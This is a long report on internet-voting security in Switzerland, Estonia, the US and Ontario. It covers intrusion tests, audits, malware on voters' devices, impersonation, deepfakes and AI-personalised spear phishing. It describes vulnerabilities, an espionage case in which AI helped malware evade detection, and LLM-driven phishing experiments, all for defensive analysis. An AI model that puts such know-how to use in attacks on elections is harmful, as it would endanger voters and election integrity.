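| July 2026 | 5,479 IP addresses | 85 | 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low |

The 2019 figures come from Swiss Post's *Publications and source code* and concern an earlier system, which was never used in that form. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), as of March 2026 nobody had broken into the current system in any of the annual tests since 2022.

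The confirmed finding in the 2024 test of Swiss Post's e-voting system was a suggestion for better communication between servers. Swiss Post adopted it and paid 4,500 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post's e-voting system*. It would have paid 250,000 francs for undetected manipulation of the ballot box. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) reports 8,800 attacks in the 2025 test and one confirmed finding, which concerned how the system handled repeated invalid logins. The finding had no bearing on security. Swiss Post paid 500 francs for it and has fixed the problem.

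The 2026 test ran from 6 to 24 July and looks quite different. Swiss Post paid out about 38,000 francs. None of the findings was critical, the top level on Swiss Post's scale. The one rated high could have affected the availability of the voting server but not the security of votes already cast, according to Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*. Dauner is a Swiss Post spokesman, so this is the operator's own description of its worst result.

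The jump from one confirmed finding to six may not be due to AI, because the conditions of the test changed too. For the first time, Swiss Post switched off some of its network defences for twenty selected testers who had registered in advance (Dauner, 2026, *Ensuring greater security*). Without this outer layer, they could reach weaknesses that earlier testers could not, whatever tools they used. Dauner does not say how many of the findings came from these twenty, and neither of his articles mentions AI.

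The number of reports rose from four in 2024 to 85 in 2026. The number of participants explains little of this increase, since there were fewer IP addresses in 2026, although these are a poor measure of people because one person can use several. AI tools that write plausible but wrong reports could have caused much of the increase, since Swiss Post confirmed only 7% of the reports. Publicity or the extra 3,000 euros for each of the first three confirmed findings could also have caused much of it.

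The increase in reports had also begun before the 2026 test. Swiss Post runs a permanent bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. In the third quarter of 2025 it received 103 reports and rejected 84 of them, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). Five, all of low severity, led to improvements, and 14 were still under review. From its start in 2021 to the end of March 2026, the programme received 1,108 reports, six of them of high severity, and paid 244,900 euros, according to the Bundeskanzlei.

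Some testers in July 2026 probably used AI, since by then it was an ordinary tool for this kind of work. If so, it is mildly reassuring that nobody reached the votes. Stronger evidence would require comparing testers with and without AI under the same conditions.

### What the hired auditors found

The Chancellery also pays specialists to attack the system and gives them the source code, the documentation and a test environment. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense carried out at least four such audits between January 2025 and March 2026. The first, *Evoting Web application 1.4.4.4*, produced only a remark about outdated software.

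The July 2025 audit had the most serious results, with two moderate and two low-severity findings. All four concerned software that election staff use. An attacker who could tamper with the data loaded into that software and then trick a user might, under certain conditions, have taken over the computer that prepares the election. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.4.5.1 / 1.4.5.2 Security Audit Report* (2025) records that a corrected version resolved three of the four findings within weeks. The fourth, an outdated component rated moderate, remained at the retest.

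Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.2.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) describes two low-severity weaknesses that auditors found in Swiss Post's voting server in December 2025. Some administrative functions did not check who was using them, and an intruder could have altered text and images on the voting site. Only the outer firewall kept outsiders away from these functions. When Swiss Post turned the firewall off at the auditors' request, the auditors could block voting cards without logging in, which at scale could have kept people from voting online. The report recommends building access checks into the application itself and rates this as easy to do. Seven months later, the public testers worked with part of the same outer protection switched off and may have found similar weaknesses.

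The March 2026 audit found no fault in the voting site and one low-severity weakness in the operators' software, which a dishonest operator, or someone who had taken over an operator's computer, could have used to disrupt the vote. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) again describes the repair, stricter checks on what operators type in, as easy. The auditors found no way to change or reveal votes, because the design does not depend on that computer being secure.

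Orange Cyberdefense calculates risk from the harm a flaw could do and the probability that someone finds and exploits it. A flaw that could do great harm can therefore get a modest rating because it is difficult to exploit, as happened in July 2025. If AI makes exploitation easier, the same flaw deserves a higher rating even if the code hasn't changed. But the main obstacle in most of these cases was a lack of access or privileges, which AI does less to overcome.

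The auditors had 15 or 16 working days for each of the last three audits, and in December they said they could not fully assess every component in that time. Academic reviewers face the same problem. For their *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*, Haines and Pereira (2026) examined only the changes that seemed important, because the changes ran to more than 100,000 lines. They thought the quality of the software was still improving. AI may help defenders more here than anywhere else, since a model can read all 100,000 lines, although someone still has to judge its findings.

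### What the tests leave out

The absence of a successful break-in is weak evidence that a break-in is impossible. Wolchok and colleagues made this point about their own break-in in Washington. Testers usually have fewer resources and weaker motives than real attackers, and they may also be unlucky. The Washington server's logs showed only a handful of simple attempts by other testers. If the Michigan team had not taken part, the city might have concluded that its system was safe.

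Careful reading uncovered the worst known flaws in Swiss online voting, which intrusion tests would probably have missed. During a four-week intrusion test in 2019, thousands of people attacked the system and produced 16 findings of the lowest grade. In the same period, researchers who read the published source code found serious flaws in the system's proofs and checks, and the trials stopped. In 2021, when there was no intrusion test, the bug bounty programme recorded a high-severity flaw in the cryptographic protocol, which Swiss Post corrected before the system went into use. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) also describes a related flaw that could have let an attacker replace the key that encrypts the votes.

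The public tests also largely exclude insiders. Bounty hunters start from the internet with a sample voting card, whereas an administrator already has a password and legitimate access to the building. The Chancellery therefore has independent experts review how Swiss Post runs the system as well as the software itself. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025), for example, assesses the system against a list of criteria. In such an audit, experts can confirm that a sensitive step requires two people to be present, but they are much less able to judge whether both people are honest.

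Outside testers may not lawfully attack a supplier either, although suppliers are an obvious way in. In July 2025 the auditors noticed that the Swiss system used an open-source package whose maintainer had just been compromised. Attackers had published versions of the package containing malicious code. The Swiss system was unharmed because it used the clean versions released immediately before the malicious ones. The Bundeskanzlei names ransomware and attacks through suppliers as the main cyber threats to Switzerland's critical infrastructure. Swisscom, the telecoms company, will also run part of the voting system from 2028, Inside IT reported in November 2026. Dividing the work between two companies could make it harder for one corrupt employee to do damage, but it also gives attackers a second organisation to target.

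These tests probably represent a patient state attacker worst. A state can prepare for years, while the 2026 test lasted 19 days, and a state has no reason to report what it finds. The Bundeskanzlei notes that state spies increasingly use flaws unknown to the manufacturer, and that Swiss intelligence cannot rule out that they will later use such access for sabotage. A reward of 230,000 euros may tempt a freelance researcher, but a government trying to influence another country's election could easily pay more.

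The Chancellery answers part of this concern well by planning for the most capable attacker it can imagine. It argues that defences built for that attacker are enough for weaker ones, so many unskilled newcomers using AI would change little. This is the right way to design a voting system, and the main reason to worry less about Switzerland than about an email ballot. But it assumes that the defences work as designed, and the 2019 flaws showed that they sometimes don't.

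The Bundeskanzlei seems to have an outdated view of AI. It says that generative AI poses no new risk of its own but can make other attacks more effective, especially those that trick people with cloned voices. It adds that progress in AI has so far had no disruptive effect on the threats, but bases this on a report by the federal cybersecurity office covering the second half of 2024, before Anthropic's espionage case and the jump in AISI's results.

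### Which weaknesses relied on scarce skill

The table sorts the weaknesses by what an attacker lacked. The judgements in the last column are rough because nobody has tested AI on most of these weaknesses.

| Weakness | What an attacker needs | Protected by a skill barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake in Washington, 2010 | The ability to read code and spot the error | Mainly |
| Outside component in iVote, 2015 | Expertise, applied within days | Mainly |
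| Unchecked functions behind the Swiss firewall, 2025 | A way past the firewall | Mainly, until the application has its own checks |
| Flaws in the Swiss protocol, 2019 and 2021 | Rare expertise to find them, and usually control of a server to use them | Partly |
| Outdated parts in Swiss staff software, 2025 | Knowledge of published flaws, and a way to reach an isolated computer | Partly |
| Malicious code from a supplier, 2025 | Control of the supplier's account or staff | Partly |
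| Dishonest operator, 2026 | A job or an accomplice | Hardly |
| Flooding a server with traffic | Capacity, which criminals already sell | Hardly |

The first three are the most urgent, because attackers can use AI directly against their main protection and because the repairs are easy if someone finds the problems in time. The Swiss case also shows how a second layer of defence can hide a weakness in the first. As long as the firewall worked, the missing checks did no harm, and public testers had no reason to notice them.

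The operator belongs near the bottom of the ranking only if the operator is dishonest, because AI makes it easier to deceive an honest one. All three audits from July 2025 onwards excluded such deception, along with floods of traffic, so their results don't show how election staff would respond to attempts to deceive them.

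## Tampering on the voter's phone or computer

An election authority can choose, test and continuously monitor its own servers, but it has no such control over voters' phones and computers, which may run outdated software or carry malware their owners haven't noticed. These devices handle the vote before it is encrypted, so malware can change it while the screen still shows the voter's choice. The server then receives a properly encrypted and signed vote that shows no sign of the change.

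Officials can't later correct votes that were changed on the voter's device. Some US election offices print the ballots they receive over the internet, which can look like a paper trail. Free Speech For People (2026), a US campaign group, points out that if an attacker changes a vote before it reaches the election office, the printout shows the attacker's choice. A risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of the paper ballots, would then confirm the wrong votes.

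### Estonia's voting application

In October 2013 four researchers were accredited observers of Estonia's municipal elections. They visited the server room, interviewed officials and developers, and studied the published server code and nearly 20 hours of official video. Their team then rebuilt the system in a laboratory and attacked it during a mock election. Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues presented the work at a conference in November 2014, in the paper *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*. The team's longer technical report, by Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, had appeared that May.

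In Estonia, the voter's signing key never leaves the ID card, and each signature requires a PIN. But the voter types the PIN on the computer, so the team's demonstration malware could record the PIN and have the card sign a different vote. Estonia also gave voters a phone app for checking what the server had recorded, and the team found two ways to get around this check. In one, the malware replaced the vote after the short period for checking had ended. In the other, the phone had malware too and displayed the choice the voter expected to see.

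Both methods would be hard to hide on a large scale. Halderman and colleagues note that the first would produce a suspicious number of replacement votes. The second requires the attacker to infect two devices for each voter, and a voter who borrowed someone else's phone for the check might discover the fraud.

The laboratory copy differed from the real system. The team had no Estonian ID cards, so it imitated them in software, and it had to recreate some unpublished parts of the servers. It designed its attacks not to depend on these substitutes, so the differences probably matter little for the findings about voters' computers.

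The team praised the ID cards and the officials' willingness to publish code, but recommended that Estonia stop online voting. Estonia continued, and its Internet Voting Committee already maintained that the system was as reliable and secure as traditional voting. The share of voters who vote online has risen from 21.2% in 2013 to more than half. Since 2013, Estonia has added the separate register of votes and the auditor's repeat of the count, which guard against dishonest servers but not against infected computers. One signatory of the January 2026 statement, replying to a reader on the Princeton CITP site, wrote that Estonia's system remains vulnerable to attacks on the voter's device, but credited the country with long experience of withstanding Russian cyberattacks.

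### The Voatz app

Specter, Koppel and Weitzner at MIT had much less to work with when they examined Voatz, the phone app that West Virginia tried in 2018. For their paper, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (2020), they had only the Android app that anyone could download. Voatz had declined to describe its system in detail, citing its intellectual property. When a University of Michigan researcher examined the app in 2018, the company reported this to the authorities, and the FBI opened an investigation. The MIT team therefore avoided the company's servers. It took the app apart, wrote a small server that could communicate with it, and held mock elections.

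The team found that anyone with full control of the phone could read, change or block the vote while the screen showed nothing unusual. Voatz had told voters that the app would not let them vote on a compromised phone. The app relied on a built-in commercial malware scanner to prevent this, but the team disabled the scanner with little effort. Any scanner that runs on the device it checks has this weakness, because software that controls the phone also controls the scanner.

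Someone who could only watch Voatz's encrypted traffic might still infer a voter's choice from the length of the message. Voatz also advertised its use of a blockchain, a record that several computers keep jointly so that nobody can easily alter it afterwards. The blockchain could not protect votes from malware that changed them on the phone, or from the company's own server, which handled each vote before it reached the blockchain.

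CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found the research credible and put the researchers in touch with Voatz, according to a letter from Free Speech For People (2020). CoinDesk (2020) reported that a separate review by the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, raised fewer concerns, and that an election official overseeing use of the app thought the MIT study was missing data. That criticism is fair for the study's conclusions about the servers, which the researchers had to make assumptions about, but less convincing for its conclusions about the phone, because they tested the company's own app.

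The security firm Trail of Bits then assessed Voatz. Its *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) notes that four earlier security assessments had not settled the doubts about the platform, which by Voatz's count had handled more than 80,000 votes in over 50 elections.

West Virginia switched to another system, OmniBallot, in 2020, but the Voatz app is still in use. Voatz reports that 15 Ontario cities chose it for their 2022 elections and that it completed elections in Canada, the United States and Mexico in 2024. According to its *Bug Bounty Program*, the company has paid nearly $66,000 to people who reported flaws and finished its tenth round of testing in November 2025. Testers must be able to reproduce a problem in the real world on an off-the-shelf phone. This rule filters out unrealistic reports, but it may also exclude the most serious findings of 2020, which concern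 phones that an attacker already controls.

### OmniBallot and the data it collected

OmniBallot, from the Seattle company Democracy Live, is a website that voters open in their browser. *Security Analysis of the Democracy Live Online Voting System* (Specter and Halderman, presented in 2021) found that seven state governments and 98 smaller jurisdictions had OmniBallot sites in May 2020. Most used them to deliver blank ballots, and only six appeared to let voters return marked ballots online.

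The two researchers studied the version that Delaware used in its 2020 presidential primary. They saved the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, ran it with their own stand-in server, and compared the results with a record of the traffic from one Delaware voter's session. They never logged in as a voter, and they could not examine Democracy Live's servers.

Their main criticism was that the design gave nobody a way to check a vote. Voters saw a preview of their ballot before submitting it, but malware could display a correct preview and submit a different ballot. The voter, the officials and Democracy Live would all have been unable to detect the change. The company stored ballots in a form that was hard to alter, but this did not protect them from being changed before they arrived. The page also ran code from the servers of Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, so a dishonest employee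 or an intruder at any of these companies could potentially have changed votes.

Democracy Live also received a great deal of information about voters:

| Data | Voter downloads a blank ballot | Voter marks the ballot online and prints it | Voter returns the ballot online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, date of birth, party, approximate location and part of the social security number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
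| Choices on the ballot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Browser fingerprint, a set of details that can identify a particular browser | No | No | Yes |

Even Delaware voters who marked a ballot online and then mailed it in revealed their names and choices to a private company. Specter and Halderman point out that this was technically unnecessary, because some other places used a version of OmniBallot that filled in the ballot on the voter's own computer. The site also sent Google each voter's ID number, which can be used to find the person's name, address, telephone number and party in Delaware's public voter file.

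Before the study, OmniBallot had no privacy policy, and it was unclear whether the law limited what the company could do with the data. The researchers warned that someone could use the data to target political advertising or disinformation. AI makes the data more useful for this purpose because it can cheaply write a different message for each voter.

Democracy Live's president, Bryan Finney, acknowledged that some of the criticism was constructive, but replied in Government Technology's *Popular Internet Voting Vendor Can Be Hacked, Researchers Warn* that the system had "never been compromised" in over a decade and that outside firms had tested it. According to Engadget's *Study finds security holes in online voting*, the company also argued that the researchers had found no technical vulnerabilities and that its portal was better than email or fax. Much of this may be true, but it doesn't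 answer the criticism. If nobody can tell whether someone changed a vote, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no one did.

The company adopted a privacy policy that forbade using voters' data for anything except handling their ballots, but set no explicit limit on how long the company could keep the data. It also dropped a rule that prohibited researchers from disclosing flaws without its permission. Delaware and New Jersey stopped using OmniBallot for online voting, but Delaware continued to accept ballots through a webmail service, which Specter and Halderman thought was not necessarily any safer.

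OmniBallot remains in use elsewhere. In *Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act (UOCAVA)*, West Virginia's Secretary of State tells military and overseas voters that they may submit their ballots through the OmniBallot portal. Colorado has used Democracy Live's service since 2012. Illinois uses it to deliver ballots to voters with disabilities, who must print the ballots and return them on paper.

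The Illinois Security of Remote Vote by Mail Task Force considered letting voters return ballots online, but concluded in its *Final Report* (2025) that cybersecurity risks prevented it from finding a workable solution. The report includes an August 2024 letter from Synack, which Democracy Live pays to test its OmniBallot portal. Synack wrote that nearly 400 researchers had spent 980 hours looking for vulnerabilities and found none. This does not contradict the task force's conclusion, because even a flawless portal would accept a false vote from an infected laptop.

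### How voting software reaches voters

Even if a voter's device has no malware, the voter may also install a fake voting app, open a fake site, or download official software that an attacker has altered. A fake app or site can steal the voter's login details, or accept the vote and never send it. Altered official software is more dangerous because it reaches everyone who follows the voting instructions.

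The risk depends on how voters get the software. Estonians download an application from the election website, while Voatz users install theirs from an app store. Estonia's Supreme Court cited the risk of fake apps when it blocked phone voting. OmniBallot runs in the browser, which loads the page's code from the company's servers at each visit. Voters find the page through their county's website or a link in an email, according to Verified Voting's *Democracy Live OmniBallot Online and LiveBallot*.

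An emailed voting link is easy to imitate because the genuine message, like many fraudulent ones, asks the voter to click through to a page that requests personal details. Official guidance in Illinois asks election offices to advise voters to check their spam folders for the link. AI lets a forger copy the style of an official email and website quickly and in any language. Typing the address from an official letter is much safer than clicking on a link.

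Altering official software is harder, but the observers in Estonia saw how it could have happened. Election workers prepared the 2013 voting application on a computer that also had shortcuts to a gambling site and a file-sharing program. Official videos showed them downloading other software over an unprotected connection. Halderman and colleagues warned that malware on that computer could have spread to voters through the application, though they found no sign that this had happened.

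Election authorities can avoid this mistake cheaply by using a dedicated, clean computer. Outside code is a harder problem. Specter and Halderman advised Democracy Live to remove components it didn't need, such as Google's visitor statistics, and to make browsers reject certain outside files if they had changed. They did not advise it to drop large suppliers altogether, since a small firm would struggle to protect its own servers as well as a leading cloud provider does.

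### Secret code as a defence

An attacker can make a fake voting app without the real app's code, because the fake only has to look right to the voter and anyone can copy the real app's appearance from the screen. Publishing the code would save a forger some work, and Estonian officials told the observers that they kept it secret so that attackers could not modify it and distribute a lookalike.

Secrecy had also failed as a defence before AI could help attackers much. Estonia's developers had disguised their code to make it hard to read, but this did not significantly slow the research team. Voatz disguised its code more elaborately, which made one standard analysis tool crash, so Specter and colleagues needed "intensive manual analysis" to get past it. In both cases, a few academics had enough skill and time to overcome the disguise.

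AI lowers that barrier further. Analysing a closed app mostly means reading unfamiliar code, guessing what each part does and testing the guess, which coding agents can do for hours without a break. Nobody can say exactly how much time they would save on a voting app, but the Estonian study gives a hint. The team needed less than two person-weeks to devise, build and test an attack on its copy of the counting server, and most of that time went on an installation system the researchers didn't know well. AI is particularly good at helping people work with systems they don't know well.

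Time pressure may therefore also be a weaker defence. In Estonia, attackers have only about a week to analyse the application before voting ends. Halderman and colleagues assumed an attacker with enough people to analyse new software that quickly, such as a state intelligence agency. A much smaller group with AI agents might now be able to do the same.

Independent reviewers can use the same tools, but secrecy still hinders them more than it hinders criminals, because honest researchers have to consider a vendor's reporting rules and the possibility of an FBI investigation. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to notice if an insider has altered the official software.

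A recent American project took the opposite approach in November 2025, when the Mobile Voting Foundation published the code of VoteSecure, which is meant to become the core of a phone-voting system. Within two months, according to Princeton CITP, outside experts had described a flaw that could let someone steal votes. The discovery is embarrassing for the project, but far better than finding the flaw during an election.

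### What remains expensive

Malware also has to work on the devices that voters own. The Estonian study focused on the Linux version of the application, and the MIT team tested Voatz only on Android. An attacker who wants to change a national result may have to cover Windows and Mac computers, or Android phones and iPhones, each in many versions. Adapting a program to another system takes a lot of routine programming, which AI has made much easier. AI can also help malware escape detection, as in the Russian-linked espionage case that Anthropic reported in 2026.

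The attacker still has to get the malware onto voters' devices, and AI helps less with that. Many devices are already infected. Specter and Halderman mention a network of more than nine million infected PCs, run by Russian criminals, that Microsoft took down in 2020. But most infected computers are useless for changing a particular election, because their owners must be eligible to vote in it, choose to vote online and support a candidate the attacker opposes, and the attacker must reach them before they vote. Buying a previously unknown flaw in popular software could let the attacker infect devices faster, but Halderman and colleagues expected that to be expensive. AI may lower the price by making such flaws easier to find, although it also helps software makers find and repair them.

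The number of votes at risk depends heavily on how many people vote online. Suppose, for illustration, that malware is on 1% of online voters' devices. In Estonia's 2023 election, it could have affected about 3,100 of the 312,181 online votes. Illinois counted 19,185 ballots from military and overseas voters in the 2024 general election. If all of them had voted online, the same infection rate would have put about 190 votes at risk, spread over more than 100 local jurisdictions. That many votes could decide a close local contest but would rarely change a statewide one.

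Altering the official application would avoid most of the difficulty of infecting voters' devices, because voters would install the malware themselves. Election authorities should therefore protect the computers that build and distribute the software as carefully as the servers that collect the votes. However, the more devices the malware reaches, the more likely a security company, or a voter who checks the vote on an uninfected second device, is to notice it.

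Disrupting an election requires far fewer infected devices than changing its result. Halderman and colleagues warned that a small number of infections could disrupt an election if officials found some of them and could not quickly establish how far the malware had spread. Estonian law allowed officials to cancel the online votes in such a case and send those voters to polling stations. Officials would have had only days to decide, without knowing how many votes the malware had changed.

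## Impersonating voters

Malware changes a genuine voter's ballot, whereas an impostor votes in someone else's name and never has to touch that person's phone or computer. The server accepts anyone who presents the right credentials, so the encryption and the count can work perfectly on a vote that the real voter never cast. At a polling station, an impostor must appear in person for every stolen vote and may meet a clerk who knows the real voter. Online, one person can use as many identities as they can obtain. How many that is depends on what the system accepts as proof of identity:

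| Proof of identity | What an impostor needs | Can one success be repeated at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| State ID card with its own key | The card and its PIN codes | No, unless many cards share a flaw |
| Mobile-ID or Smart-ID | The phone and its PIN codes, or a voter who approves a false request | Slowly, one voter at a time |
| Code sent by post | The letter | Slowly, unless someone steals the full list of codes |
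| Posted code and birth date | The letter and the birth date | Slowly, since each letter gives one vote |
| Personal details alone | Data that many organisations hold and some have leaked | Yes |
| Emailed form with a signature | Personal details and a copy of the signature | Yes, though staff may notice a pattern |
| Selfie matched to an identity document | An image of the document and a convincing likeness | Possibly, if the same fake keeps fooling the software |

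AI can imitate a signature or a face, but it can't take a letter from someone's mailbox or guess a well-made secret key. Emailed ballots are probably the easiest to fake. Election offices typically check the voter's details and compare the signature on the form with one on file, but a picture of a signature doesn't show who sent it.

### The flaw in Estonia's ID cards

The secret key on an Estonian ID card stays inside the chip, so a thief who learns the PINs still needs the card. In 2017 this protection failed for hundreds of thousands of people at once.

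At the end of August that year, an international group of researchers warned Estonian officials about cards issued since October 2014. A code library by the German chipmaker Infineon had generated weak keys for the cards, so someone with enough computing power could calculate a card's secret key from its public key and sign as the cardholder without having the card. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) puts the number of affected cards at around 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people.

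An attacker would have needed to repeat the calculation for every card, so the cost of computing was the main protection. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that the researchers' cost estimates assumed an attacker would rent equipment, which is not the cheapest way to attack many keys. Compromising 10% of the cards used in a national vote might have been enough to change the result.

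The government urged people to sign up for Mobile-ID, which relies on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw, according to ERR News' *Potential security risk* (2017). The affected cards kept working for two more months, and Estonia held local elections with online voting in that time. On 4 November the authorities disabled the certificates of more than 760,000 cards, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). A certificate ties a key to its owner's name, and a card without a valid one cannot sign a vote. The prime minister said the state knew of no stolen identities.

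RIA and its partners had meanwhile developed an update that replaced the weak keys, and cardholders could install it from their own computers. About 330,000 cards had received it by 8 December, which was fast for a national identity system because nobody had to print new cards. But a month after the block, more than half of the blocked cards were still out of date. If the warning had come a week before a parliamentary election, officials would have had to choose between blocking the cards of half the population and accepting votes that might be forged.

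A review quoted in Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) recommended that Estonia depend less on a single identity platform and prepare to replace its cryptography quickly. Hardware keys make everyday impersonation hard, but a hidden flaw, which AI makes easier to find, can affect a large part of the electorate at once.

### Letters and birth dates in Ontario

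Ontario has no state digital identity for online voters to use. *Credential Attacks in Ontario's Online Elections* (Klassen, Brunet and colleagues, 2025) traced how 219 municipalities identified their online voters in 2022. Almost all sent each voter a PIN by post, and many also asked for a date of birth. Together they had 3.8 million eligible voters, and 154 of the municipalities had eliminated paper ballots.

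The system that the vendor Simply Voting offered for the 2026 municipal elections still uses this method. Voters log in with their date of birth and the nine-digit PIN from the letter, according to *Privacy Impact Assessment & Re-identification Risk Assessment* (Lack, 2026), which was written by the company's president.

A nine-digit PIN is hard to guess, but many people throw away the letter that contains it. Turnout across the province averaged 36.3% in 2022, so Klassen and colleagues infer that more than a million PINs went unused in the municipalities without paper ballots. One election official told them about unopened letters in the recycling bins beside shared mailboxes.

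The date of birth is then the only barrier left, and it is weak because people cannot change it and many organisations know it. One old data leak contained the full birth dates of 22,308 Ontario residents. At least 22 municipalities asked only for the year of birth, and two did not ask for a birth date.

Very few votes can decide a local contest. In the municipalities without paper ballots, the researchers counted 700 races decided by 1,000 votes or fewer, including 172 decided by 100 or fewer and 24 by ten or fewer. They rated about 70% of the 219 municipalities as being at high or extreme risk from discarded letters. The rating is rough, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and did not measure how many letters people discard. They also reported no fraudulent votes. The narrow margins and the unused PINs are better evidence of risk than the rating.

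AI changes this risk very little, since someone still has to collect the paper by hand. The effort involved, the chance of being seen and the modest rewards of winning a council seat protected these elections, since the fraud never required much skill.

Some voters receive other people's credentials without stealing them. Cardillo, Akinyokun and Essex explain in *Online Voting in Ontario Municipal Elections* that the voter lists for the 2018 elections came largely from a body that assesses property for tax. They heard of tenants who received no letter and of people with several properties who received several. In Dryden in 2022, some voters got one set of credentials from the city and another from the school board, so they could vote more than once for school trustees. The Western Standard reported that officials suspended the election and planned to hold it again. Four years later, in North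 Bay's first fully online election, residents received voter cards for strangers and dead people. The city blamed outdated data from the provincial election agency, according to CTV News' *North Bay online voting begins amid voter card concerns* (2026).

To steal codes in bulk, an attacker would need access to an organisation that holds all of them. Simply Voting generates the PINs, stores them with the voters' records and sends them to a printing company. Lack lists sensible precautions, including encryption, a yearly outside security test and criminal background checks at the printer. But the records also contain voters' birth dates, so a break-in at the vendor could expose both parts of the login. AI matters for posted codes because it makes such break-ins easier.

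Swiss cantons also send codes by post and have to trust whoever prints them. The return codes come in the same envelope, so they help a voter detect malware but don't stop a thief who has the whole letter.

Impostors can also imitate the voting site. Klassen and colleagues found that a portal the vendor Scytl ran for up to a million Ontario voters in 2022 lacked a setting that stops other websites from displaying the real voting page inside their own. An attacker could have disguised the page to mislead people into voting for the wrong candidate. Scytl turned on the setting the day after it met the researchers, while voting was still under way.

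### Would anyone notice?

No case of mass impersonation has been proven in a public online election. This is more reassuring in Estonia than in Ontario. Estonians use their ID cards to collect prescriptions and make bank transfers, so they would soon notice if a card were stolen. An Ontarian who throws away the unopened letter containing their voting PIN probably won't try to vote, and so won't find out that someone else has used the PIN.

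People who try to vote and learn that the system has already recorded a vote in their name are the most likely to report it. Their complaints could reveal fraud, but officials could not remove the fraudulent votes if the system stores each ballot without any reference to the voter, as Simply Voting does.

### Faces and identity documents

For West Virginia's 2018 trial, Voatz asked voters to photograph an identity document and record a video selfie so it could compare the faces. AI can now imitate faces too, so this check may be less of an improvement on asking for a birth date than it seems. Canada's electronic intelligence agency, CSE, states in *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) that making a convincing deepfake takes only a few seconds of video or audio and little technical skill. The report describes a 2024 case in which criminals posed as a company's finance chief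 on a video call and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer nearly 35 million Canadian dollars.

That deepfake fooled a person, not software built to detect fake faces, so it is only indirect evidence about voting apps. No published test appears to have measured how often deepfakes get past a voting system's identity check. The MIT researchers who reverse-engineered the Voatz app in 2020 had no access to its servers, so they could not tell how well the company rejected impostors. Companies that sell identity checks publish alarming figures on deepfake fraud, but they can count only the fakes they catch.

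An election authority shouldn't use a selfie check to decide who may vote if the check's error rate is unknown. A fake that passes the software once may pass it many times, and voters can't change their faces if their photographs and documents leak. Human reviewers would slow an attacker down, but the Hong Kong case suggests that they make mistakes too.

Not all of Voatz's Ontario customers relied on facial recognition. Klassen and colleagues list a full date of birth as a credential in both Arnprior and Burlington in 2022. Burlington also required voters to register in advance and had one of the lower risk scores. Advance registration helps because people with no interest in voting online never receive a working credential that they might throw away.

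### What AI adds to phishing

An attacker who can't steal a voter's credential may persuade the voter to hand it over. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers have measured AI's effect on phishing much better than the effect of deepfakes.

The largest experiment on AI-written spear phishing is by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They tested 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Starting from only an email address, their software searched the web, wrote a short profile of the person and composed a matching email. An earlier and much smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen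 and colleagues, 2024), used similar methods on 101 volunteers. The shares of people who clicked the link were:

| Study | People | Generic email | Personalised by AI | Personalised by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The two studies' results differ partly because of their design. Heiding and colleagues recruited people through university flyers and mailing lists, asked for their field of work and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each group had only about 25 members, so one person's click moved the rate by four percentage points. According to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, the people in the larger study had received security training and knew they were taking part in research. The researchers in that study also used only simple AI models that run on local computers. The 54%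 is therefore probably too high for ordinary voters, while 10% may be too low for an attacker with the best current models.

The human writers had different tasks in the two studies, which may explain why the studies also appear to disagree about whether AI matches human writers. In the smaller study, experts wrote one email for a whole group of students and researchers. In the larger one, people wrote individual messages, which drew more than twice as many clicks as the AI's.

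AI has a clearer advantage in price than in quality. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about $0.03 per email, or about $300 for 10,000 emails. Researching that many people by hand would take a large staff.

Clicking a link does not by itself let an attacker cast someone's vote, and neither experiment measured how many people would have gone on to type in a secret. What a phisher can gain depends on the credential. If voters log in with a PIN and birth date, a fake site can collect everything an impostor needs, but it can't collect a key that never leaves a chip. A fraudster may still trick someone into using that key to approve a signature they didn't request. This is probably easier with a phone-based ID than with a card in a reader, and the fraudster has to deceive each voter at the right moment.

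AI can also help filter these messages. Heiding and colleagues found that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. A filter with that rate would block many genuine messages from an election office.

### Deceiving election staff

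An employee who can issue credentials is a more valuable target than a single voter. In Owen Sound, Ontario, residents whose voter information letter did not arrive in October 2026 could ask election staff to confirm their eligibility, add them to the voters' list and give them credentials, according to CKNX News Today's *Municipal voter information arriving in Owen Sound mailboxes this week* (2026). Voters need such a service, but an impostor could use it by deceiving a clerk.

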